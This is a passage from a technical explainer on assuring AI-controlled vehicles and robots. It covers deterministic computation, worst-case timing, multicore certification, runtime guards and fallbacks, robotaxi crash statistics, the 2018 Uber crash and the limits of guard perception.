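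To replay a run months later, engineers also have to preserve the configuration. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical results by fixing the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs. Small firmware differences did not affect the results, but major library updates changed the network's internal values by 1% to 5%. An investigator who has the inputs and weights but not the old software may therefore be unable to reproduce the original answer.

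### Worst-case execution time

A repeatable answer can still arrive too late. To guarantee that a program meets its deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time, which is the longest it can take on a given computer for any permitted input and starting state. The average time is of little use for a brake controller, which must finish on time every time.

On a simple processor, engineers can find the longest path through the code and add up the longest time for each instruction. They can also measure many runs and add a margin, but the slowest run they observe may not be the slowest possible. Both methods become much harder when programs share hardware.

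Caches are one reason a program's running time can vary. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a brake controller reads memory 10,000 times per cycle, and each read takes 5 nanoseconds from the cache or 100 from main memory. The reads take 0.05 ms if all the data are in the cache and 1 ms if none are. Another program on the same chip can force the controller to read from main memory by filling the cache with its own data.

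If the chip has four cores, and the other three each have a request waiting ahead of every read, each read takes 400 nanoseconds and the total rises to 4 ms. The controller is now 80 times slower, with the same code and input. If its deadline is 2 ms, it will miss that deadline in service even though it passes every test on an otherwise idle chip.

GPUs add further uncertainty because their designers optimise for average speed. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GPU greatly shortens a neural network's average response time but makes the delays highly variable, especially when several networks share it. A conventional image classifier performs the same number of calculations for every image, so most of the variation in its response time comes from the platform. A language model's running time also depends on the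 length of its reply, which designers would have to cap.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aircraft manufacturers have faced this problem since multicore chips began to replace single-core ones. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) sets out one accepted way to show that such a chip is safe. It applies when at least two cores are active and the chip or any program on it has assurance level A, B or C. Its definition of determinism covers both repeatability and timing. For the two highest levels, manufacturers have to:

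- record the chip's settings, including whether it may slow down or switch off cores to save energy;
- find the interference channels, meaning the shared parts through which one program can affect another, and verify the remedy for each;
- show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the chip can supply, even in the worst case;
- verify that every program works correctly and has enough time when all the software is running on the real chip;
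- detect failures of the chip and contain their effects within the equipment, if necessary with an independent "safety net" outside the chip.

EASA prefers testing on the real chip to simulation because the chip's internal mechanisms are proprietary and a simulation is less likely to reproduce their timing. At level C, engineers may omit the interference analysis if the programs don't need strict isolation, but they must then test all the software together.

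AMC 20-193 does not cover some features, such as moving programs between cores during operation and simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once. *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's counterpart, explains that industry and regulators don't yet know enough about multithreading to write guidance for certifying it. The objectives also exclude interactions with graphics processors (GPUs) that work only under another core's control. Following AMC 20-193 in full therefore does not show that a neural network on a GPU will meet its deadline.

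### Partitioning, and catching hardware faults

The guidance lets engineers test each program and measure its worst-case execution time separately if they prove that the platform keeps programs apart in both space and time. They can then update the AI without repeating every test of the guard.

Isolation in space relies on memory protection. Hardware compares every memory access with a table of permissions, so if a faulty AI program tries to write into the guard's memory, the processor blocks it. Devices such as network cards can also write to memory directly, so their accesses need a similar check. Memory protection does not detect a wrong value that the AI sends through a permitted channel, so the guard still has to check every message from the AI.

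Some trusted software has to set up the permissions. A separation kernel is a very small operating system that mainly keeps partitions apart and allows only approved communication between them. A hypervisor does the same for complete operating systems, so Linux and a simpler real-time system can run side by side on one chip. EASA expects this software to have at least the assurance level of the most critical program it separates, because a fault in it could expose all the programs at once. Keeping the software small makes that assurance level achievable.

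Isolation in time stops one program from using another's share of the processor. The simplest method is a fixed timetable. Suppose the guard runs for the first 2 ms of every 10 ms and the AI has the other 8. If a sensor reading arrives just after the guard's turn begins, the guard may not use it until its next turn, but will finish processing it within 12 ms of its arrival. At 20 m/s, a car covers 24 cm in that time. The 12 ms limit holds even if the AI crashes or enters an endless loop, provided the guard's worst-case execution time is below 2 ms. On a multicore chip, a timetable is not enough, because programs on other cores still compete for memory. The hypervisor must also divide up the cache and limit how much memory traffic each partition can generate.

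Partitioning does not help if the guard hangs. A watchdog timer addresses that fault with a separate countdown that the program must keep resetting. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer restarts the computer or triggers a safe action such as braking. It detects a program that has stopped or become too slow, but not one that produces wrong answers on time.

Radiation and electrical noise can also flip a bit in memory. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word, typically 8 for every 64 bits of data, which let the hardware correct any single flipped bit and detect when two have flipped. This only protects stored data, so if the processor adds two numbers wrongly, the memory will store the wrong sum.

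Lockstep processors detect that fault by running the same program on two cores with the same inputs and comparing the outputs. A mismatch doesn't show which core failed, so the system has to stop or switch to a fallback. UK CAA (2020), in published comments on the draft of AMC 20-193, notes that three cores can vote and carry on. EASA exempts cores in lockstep from its multicore objectives. Lockstep cannot detect a mistake in the program, because all the cores produce the same wrong output.

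### An AI and its guard on one chip

Nesti and colleagues, at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, combined these ideas with Simplex. A hypervisor called CLARE divides one chip into two domains. The "rich" domain runs the neural network under Linux, and the researchers assume it may fail, respond late or be compromised by an attacker. The "safe" domain contains the fallback and the guard, and controls the motors. The domains exchange data only through approved areas of memory.

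The first test of the design used a rotary inverted pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright on its end. A small neural network with 769 weights and biases controlled the motor. Every 2 ms, the guard checked whether the fallback could still recover the pole and whether a new command had arrived from the network, so it could handle a late command like a dangerous one. When someone pushed the pole, the network began to lose control and the guard switched to the fallback. The network took over again once the pole was steady.

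The timings show why the separation is useful. Across 10,000 samples, each step of the guard's work took less than 0.004 ms. The round trip to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, against a deadline of 4 ms. If the time varies nearly fourteenfold for a tiny network on an ordinary processor, engineers are unlikely to be able to guarantee tight deadlines for a large one under Linux.

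These are the longest times measured, and the true worst case may be longer. The guard also checked the pole's current state instead of predicting the next one, although the guarantee strictly requires a prediction. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. The omission caused no problems in the tests.

The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 m long. The safe domain read the lidar and lowered the speed limit as the rover approached an obstacle, down to a full stop. The rich domain had the camera and the internet connection. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within the lidar's 100 ms cycle. In a simulated attack, an outside user doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, but the guard limited its speed near the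 walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that this was hardly a real cyberattack, because the outside user changed a setting that the researchers had provided for the purpose. Nobody tried to break out of the rich domain, so the experiment tested the speed limits more than the isolation. Both rover domains ran Linux, although the safe one had a minimal version without internet access. The neural networks were small enough to run without a GPU, the component whose timing is hardest to bound. Three of the researchers have financial ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE.

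The design also had practical drawbacks. The researchers had to assign every sensor and port to one domain, and the rover's safe domain needed two of the four cores. Even so, the experiments show that a guard can keep its timing on the same chip as an unpredictable network, which matters for small robots and drones that cannot carry a second computer.

### Which parts need determinism

A repeatable network also repeats its mistakes, as a frozen classifier that relies on snow would. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a system can satisfy their definition and still produce wrong results.

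Supporters can reply that a repeatable mistake is much easier to fix. Suppose an error appears in 8 runs out of 1,000, as the rarer birthplace did in the Feynman replies. One clean run after a repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because 99.2% of runs were clean before. If the repair changed nothing, the probability of an unbroken streak of clean runs would fall below 5% only at 373 runs. On a repeatable platform, engineers can replay the failure and see at once whether that case has changed.

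Producing identical output for identical images helps mainly in the laboratory. On the road, a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, and noise in its images usually matters far more than rounding. Repeatability therefore does little to protect pedestrians directly, and the network's accuracy and its stability under small changes in the image matter more.

The guard, the fallback and the switch between them are the parts that really need a predictable platform. They must meet their deadlines, and no other software may corrupt or delay them. Strict repeatability matters less for their proofs, because a proof can cover every permitted outcome. But lockstep requires it, because the comparator treats any difference between the cores as a fault. These programs are small and conventional, so engineers can usually make them repeatable with little effort.

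A primary component behind a capable guard can have much looser timing and repeatability requirements. It may behave randomly and occasionally run late, as long as the guard detects any resulting problem and the fallback can handle it. Repeatability still helps engineers debug the component and replay incidents. If no adequate guard exists, as may be the case for a car's perception, the network itself must meet the strict deadline. Its test results are also valid only if the version in service behaves like the one engineers tested, within a tolerance they have justified.

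Repeatability matters more to an auditor who reruns a model to check that a company used the one it declared. Without it, the auditor can't easily tell whether a different output comes from a substituted model or from rounding.

Repeatable computation also helps with training. DeepSeek's engineers use it to trace sudden jumps in a model's error to their numerical causes. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another updates its weights, and small numerical differences between the two can build up. Thinking Machines saw one such training run collapse, while a run with identical arithmetic in both programs was stable. A run with a standard statistical correction was also stable, so exact repeatability was not the only way to prevent the collapse.

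## Fifth view: judge the whole system by its measured record

Supporters of the fifth view would count how often the complete system is involved in harm, compare that with the record of the human drivers it replaces, and let developers design the internals as they like. A company can guard its planner, document its training data and partition its computers, and its cars may still crash more often than a competitor's.

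### The argument for end-to-end driving

This view suits developers of end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network maps sensor data directly to a path for the car. Such a system has no separate perception and planning software for engineers to assess. Tesla and the British company Wayve both build driving software broadly this way.

The technical argument is that an imposed structure can discard information. Suppose perception software $g$ reduces a camera image $x$ to a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and the planner $p$ receives only the list. Then

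$$g(x_1) = g(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p(g(x_1)) = p(g(x_2))$$

If two scenes produce the same list, the car has to do the same thing in both. But a pedestrian at the kerb may be watching the traffic in one scene and looking at a phone in the other, and a good driver would slow down for the second. Engineers can add "looking at a phone" to the list, but they would have to think of every such detail in advance. An end-to-end network also discards most of the image, but it learns during training which details to keep, based on what improves the path.

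Scores for separate parts can also mislead, as with the taxiing drone whose controller tolerated its network's errors. A crash count avoids this problem and includes accidents in which no single part failed.

The political argument is simpler because it holds that people care about crashes, not about how a system is designed. In July 2026, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wrote in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that these technologies "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles".

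### What the robotaxi records show

The fullest public record belongs to Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published differences and percentages imply these totals:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
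|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for uncertainty in the human rate. The counts include every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a Waymo car in traffic, regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

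Waymo compares its vehicles with human-driven passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. Its analysts weight the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller, but still about 74%.

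An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers, who work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, even with doubtful cases included.

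Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with a nonfatal injury was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo's cars very rarely rear-ended another vehicle, but other drivers rear-ended them only 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, and that difference could be due to chance.

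Part of the injury reduction comes from empty cars, since nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with nobody on board. Empty cars don't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because the airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Comparing Waymo with the average human driver also favors Waymo, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo reports that a study led by the insurer Swiss Re compared it with drivers of recent cars, across 25 million miles, and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

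Comparisons with other groups of drivers remain in dispute. A report by Impact NYC concluded that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes involving serious injury or death than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) rejects that finding. Waymo says no public data allow a reliable comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

The evidence is strong for common injuries but weak for deaths. Two teams using different methods found large reductions in common injuries, and chance cannot explain them. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but they would have expected only about 1.1 at the human rate, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of none. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and publishes no separate comparison, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes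 from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator and come from a small area.

The figures are also weak evidence about other companies. Most publish few mileage figures or none, and no national rule requires them to. DSHR (2026), a technology blog, quotes a journalist who puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times the human rate, even with a safety monitor in the front seat. The estimate is second-hand, but it is a reason not to assume that every robotaxi performs as well as Waymo's. Waymo's results also do not show that architecture is unimportant. Waymo evaluates the vehicle's architecture as well as its driving before it releases a new version, and it states that the crash comparison is not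 meant to establish whether the system is safe enough.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Counting works for injuries because they are fairly common. It breaks down at aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby start from a simple prediction: after $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is about 50–50. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible beforehand. The chance of surviving $m$ more hours is then

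$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(n+m)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda} = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

which is one half when $m = n$. Even this modest confidence in a billion hours of safe operation requires a billion hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, it would still take well over 100 years.

Most regulators would want better odds than even. If the true rate is $\lambda$, the chance of seeing no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Engineers can reject that rate with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

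$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support a rate of one failure per billion hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Waymo's whole record is roughly 9 million hours at an average of 30 mph.

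The rule gives more achievable numbers for cars. Americans have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse. But matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold improvement would be far from good enough, because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. They consider a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. A hundredfold improvement would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate, about 110 times what Waymo has driven.

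The case of Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, supports Diess's judgement about the public, because few people responded to its 2023 crash by asking for its average crash rate. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts how, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then drove 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned underneath. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, though the crash was not the only reason, as regulators had also found the company less than truthful about it.

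The statistics also hold only if the test miles are a random sample of future driving and someone correctly recognises every failure. A million miles on sunny suburban roads would not be a random sample of driving that includes snowy cities. Some engineers try to avoid the long tests by multiplying the failure rates of two separate channels, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

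### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft do meet their target, because development assurance gives engineers good reason to believe a design contains no dangerous faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with the test hours, under the most pessimistic assumption about how a faulty system would behave.

Let $p$ be the prior confidence that the system has no faults and will never fail, and let $\lambda$ be its failure rate if it does have some. After $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving $m$ more is

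$$\frac{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\lambda(n+m)}}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\lambda n}}$$

Nobody knows the failure rate $\lambda$, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest result. A very high rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one hardly matters, so the worst case lies in between. With $p$ = 95%, the chance of surviving another $10n$ hours is at least 96%. Without prior knowledge, the earlier formula gives only 1 in 11, or 9%. This is what Bloomfield and Rushby mean when they say that, with 95% confidence, $n$ hours of safe operation can support about $10n$ more.

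Most of that 96% comes from the engineers' prior confidence, not the test hours. If they are only 50% confident at the start, the guaranteed chance falls to about 60%. The test hours add most to predictions about the near future. With 95% prior confidence, the chance of surviving the next $n$ hours is at least 98.7%, compared with 96% for the next $10n$.

The manufacturer of a growing fleet can therefore extend its claim year by year, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Only a few copies of a new aircraft fly at first, so the manufacturer might need confidence for just 100,000 hours in the first year. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and 100 test copies could complete them in just over four days. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support confidence for a million hours in the next period. Four such steps after the first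 year would take the fleet to a billion hours.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts the method if there is justified confidence beforehand, but points out that early users still bear more risk than later ones. They concede this but reply that the estimated risk is already tolerable in the first year and that later experience only reduces it further. This seems a fair answer for an aircraft if engineers have examined its design in depth, but it would not excuse a company that put an unproven car on the road to find out whether it was safe.

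Engineers cannot examine an end-to-end network's design in the same way, so it is unclear where the initial 95% would come from. A developer who relies on outcomes alone has only the 50–50 rule, under which the fleet must already have driven as far as the developer wants to predict. That may be enough for minor injuries, which the developer can count within weeks. Koopman, in an online comment, expects it to take years to learn the net effect on safety at scale, and calls Waymo's claims overstated. After the IIHS study, that criticism looks too strong for common injuries, but it is still reasonable for deaths.

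### What a software update does to the record

Sooner or later a fault will appear in a fleet, and the operator should fix it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating. The National Academies observe that developers also have to keep retraining self-driving cars, because cars on open roads will keep meeting new kinds of object, such as unfamiliar vehicles.

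However, each update weakens the record, because the failure-free hours come from the old version and, strictly speaking, none of them count for the new one. Retraining can change any weight in an end-to-end network, so a version that handles roadworks better may handle cyclists worse.

Suppose a software version drives 10 million miles before the next update replaces it. If it were as dangerous as human drivers, it would have about 38 injury crashes by Waymo's human benchmark, compared with about 7 at Waymo's current rate, so the operator would notice. It would have about two serious-injury crashes by the same benchmark, with a 12% chance of having none. The chance of seeing no deaths would be 80% at the human rate in the IIHS study. An operator can therefore check each version for common harms, but not for the rarest and most severe ones.

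Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and assesses each new version separately before release. The pooled record is better evidence about the company's development process than about any one version. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo now reports. A process that has kept results this steady through years of updates will probably produce another good version. This inference is weaker for unusually large changes, such as a new sensor set or a new type of road.

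Insurers often handle a partly relevant record by credibility weighting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) considers self-driving cars whose operating domain changes. In the simplest version, the insurer averages the fleet's own rate with a general benchmark:

$$r = Z\,r_{\text{own}} + (1-Z)\,r_{\text{benchmark}}$$

The weight $Z$ is 1 for a fully relevant record and 0 for an irrelevant one. Waymo's measured rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and its human benchmark is 3.77. At $Z$ = 0.5, the insurer would assume a rate of 2.2 for the new version, more than three times the measured rate.

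Architecture can justify a higher weight. If a planner sits behind a fixed interface in its own partition, engineers can replace it without altering the perception software or the brakes, and the evidence about those parts remains relevant. Engineers still have to check that the new planner does not put the old parts in unfamiliar situations. If it steers the car closer to parked vans, for example, the cameras will detect pedestrians later.

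Engineers can keep using an unchanged guard's record after other parts of the system change, provided they count successes per intervention and not per mile. If the guard makes 3,000 emergency stops without a failure, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will fail. That figure still applies after the planner changes if the emergencies are of the same kind. But if the new planner causes twice as many emergencies, the expected number of failed stops also doubles, even though the guard is as reliable as before.

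Engineers can replay recorded sensor data from old journeys through a new software version, and a repeatable platform ensures that any difference in behaviour comes from the update. Replay works only until the new version would have steered differently, because the recording does not show what the cameras would have seen from the new path. After that point, engineers need a simulator. They can also run the new version in an isolated partition of a working car, where it receives live data but cannot reach the actuators, and compare its choices with those of the version in control.

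Developers of end-to-end systems can use recordings, isolated trials and an external guard without dividing up the network. However, they cannot retrain half of the driving task and still rely on the evidence for the other half unless they build a boundary between the two.

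## Can the guard know enough about the world?

A guard needs the distance to an obstacle to stop a car in time. On city streets, the obstacle detector is usually a neural network much like the one the guard is meant to check. Supporters of guards hope that simpler sensing will be good enough to prevent the worst accidents. Supporters of learning assurance reply that such sensing is too crude for open roads, so engineers will have to assure the learned perception anyway.

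Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guard uses no AI to perceive the world or act on it. An aircraft inside a geofence can meet this standard because its guard needs only conventional navigation, but a car among pedestrians generally cannot. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track.

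Zheng and colleagues want a runtime guard partly because perception is uncertain, but that uncertainty also weakens any guard that relies on perception.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any pedestrian crossing. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as follows:

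| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
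| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted paths for her, but none put her fully in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a pedestrian crossing, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

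At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 m away. With the braking figures from the earlier dry-road example, it needed about 43 m to stop, so a correct prediction could still have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, it was only about 22 m away. Because Uber feared false alarms, it had also programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, looked back at the road only about a second before impact.

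A guard that applied rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to the same world model would have helped little, because for most of that time the model contained a parked object or a bicycle moving along the next lane. The car also had a separate guard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which used its own radar and camera. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

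Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the true figures might be worse, but the results strongly suggest that a guard with separate perception could have saved her.

Better primary software might have done so too. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the software reclassified it. Uber reported that the new version, tested on the recorded sensor data, would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

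### What a guard can detect without AI

For one task, engineers can already guarantee perception without machine learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program groups lidar points into clusters and treats them as obstacles without identifying them. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

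$$y \ge kx + c$$

where $k$ and $c$ depend on the sensor and the program. The further away the obstacle is, the taller it has to be.

If $k$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.2 m, the program will detect any obstacle half a metre high within 30 m. With the earlier braking figures and a check every 0.1 s, a car can stop within that distance from about 56 km/h. For a person lying in the road, who might be only 30 cm high, the guaranteed range falls to 10 m and the safe speed to about 28 km/h.

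The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists. The guard can't distinguish a child from a cardboard box or read a traffic light, and its only response is a full stop. Bloomfield and Rushby see similar limits in emergency braking generally. They cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, many of which a forward-looking brake would not address. They also cite tests in which existing systems did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. Robotaxis can also cause harm without hitting anything, for example by obstructing emergency crews.

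Bloomfield and Rushby also report a counterargument. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A simple guard might therefore be enough if engineers could show that it always chose the right response in time.

A guard with learned perception could cover more hazards, but engineers would have to write rules for things they can't define in pixels. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes comparing images after a neural network has converted them into lists of numbers. "Near the obstacle" then means that the numbers for the current image are close to those for a reference image of the obstacle. This makes the rule precise, but the guard still depends on the network giving similar scenes similar numbers.

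### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to arrange AI and two kinds of guard. An *action guard* checks the AI's planned actions against a world model built by AI perception. A *backup guard* has its own conventional sensing and can override everything else. In the table, "assured" means engineers can justify strong confidence in the critical properties the guard enforces. An unassured system may still behave well most of the time.

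| | Arrangement | What the guard uses | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and AI actions, without a guard | No guard | Unassured |
| 2 | Backup guard | Conventional sensing | Assured |
| 3 | Action guard | The AI's own world model | Not assurable |
| 4 | Action guard and backup guard | The AI's world model for the first, conventional sensing for the second | Assured by the backup |
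| 5 | Action guard with its own AI perception | A separate, unassured world model | Not assurable |
| 6 | Action guard, with two different AI perception systems building one world model | The shared model, which is weakly assured | Weakly assured |
| 7 | Action guard with the same shared model, plus a backup guard | The shared model for the first, conventional sensing for the second | Assured by the backup |
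| 8 | Action guard with the shared model, plus several specialised backup guards | The shared model for the first, conventional sensing chosen to suit the conditions for the others | Assured by the backups |

All the assured designs have a backup guard that senses the world without AI. Perfect code in the action guard would not change the verdicts, because the guard could still be checking actions against false information about the world. For a car, however, "assured" is a limited claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a single backup guard viable for a geofenced vehicle, but want its coverage and abrupt interventions carefully justified before anyone relies on it in traffic.

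An action guard with its own AI perception is still not assurable, even though separate perception would probably have helped in Tempe. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that different systems together are generally more reliable than one, but the size of the improvement is hard to prove. If each system missed one pedestrian in 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. But independence cannot be assumed, because some scenes are hard for every system. Few test sets would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as in the Cruise crash.

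Two world models can also disagree and cause false alarms, which is a reason to build a single model from both perception systems. Uber's car combined its sensor data badly, by giving some sensors priority over others and preferring recent detections. Better methods exist, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to assure them.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the software start from its world model, predict what the sensors should register next, and correct the model when the readings differ. A large difference triggers slower reasoning. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the readings, the software might infer that an undetected white truck is hiding it, add the truck to the model, and change lanes as a precaution. They expect this approach to justify only modest confidence, so they still want a backup guard.

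### Layers of protection

Nuclear power stations show why engineers might add weaker layers to a system that already has an assured backup. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant starts to leave its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps it running. If the plant crosses a safety limit, a shutdown system begins a safe shutdown.

Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. The limitation system is useful because it prevents some shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Suppose the control system gets into difficulty 100 times a year and the limitation system resolves 90 of these cases, so the plant shuts down 10 times instead of 100. If the limitation system does worse than expected, the plant shuts down more often, but the shutdown system still protects it. Modest evidence that the limitation system works is therefore enough.

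*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this pattern to a car with a cardboard box in its path. The primary component classifies the object as a box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake can't identify the box and would stop the car hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own AI perception could detect an unidentified object earlier and make the car change lanes.

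Engineers have to design such layers together. The primary component may need to avoid a manoeuvre that is safe but would trigger the emergency brake. The brakes also need a rule for handling conflicting commands, which Uber's test car lacked.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest giving each backup guard a narrow operating domain, which they call a micro-ODD. One example is "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". In dense traffic, a guard could use radar and emergency braking. On an open motorway, another could use a camera and conventional image processing to detect obstacles further ahead and slow the car gently. Running all the guards at once might cause too many false alarms, so a detector would choose the right one for the conditions. The detector needs assurance too, but distinguishing a motorway from a city street is probably much easier than finding every pedestrian.

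### A limit that applies to every guard

Sometimes the sensor readings are too ambiguous for the guard to know enough about the world. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves how much this ambiguity limits any guard. The paper also covers guards that let the AI retry.

Imagine two situations that produce similar readings. In one the road is clear, so driving on is safe. In the other there is a pedestrian in the way. Three quantities matter:

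- $\bar{\alpha}$ is the risk, an upper limit on the probability that the guard approves any unsafe action when the pedestrian is there.
- $1-\beta$ is the usefulness, the probability that the guard lets the car drive on when the road is clear.
- $\delta$ is the distinguishability, the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of readings. It is 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both and 1 if they never overlap.

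The theorem is

$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

When the pedestrian is there, the guard approves driving on with probability at most $\bar{\alpha}$. The guard's decision depends only on its readings, so this probability can be at most $\delta$ higher when the road is clear. Therefore $1-\beta \le \bar{\alpha} + \delta$.

If the risk is 0.01 and the distinguishability is 0.2, the usefulness cannot exceed 0.21, so the guard would stop the car at least 79% of the time in this situation even though the road is clear. To let the car through 99% of the time at the same risk, the guard would need a distinguishability of at least 0.98.

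More readings can help, but often slowly. For one standard model of sensor noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on $\delta$ that grows with the square root of the number of readings, so a limit of 0.2 for one reading would be 0.8 for 16. If a parked van completely hides the pedestrian, $\delta$ stays at 0 however many readings the guard takes from that position.

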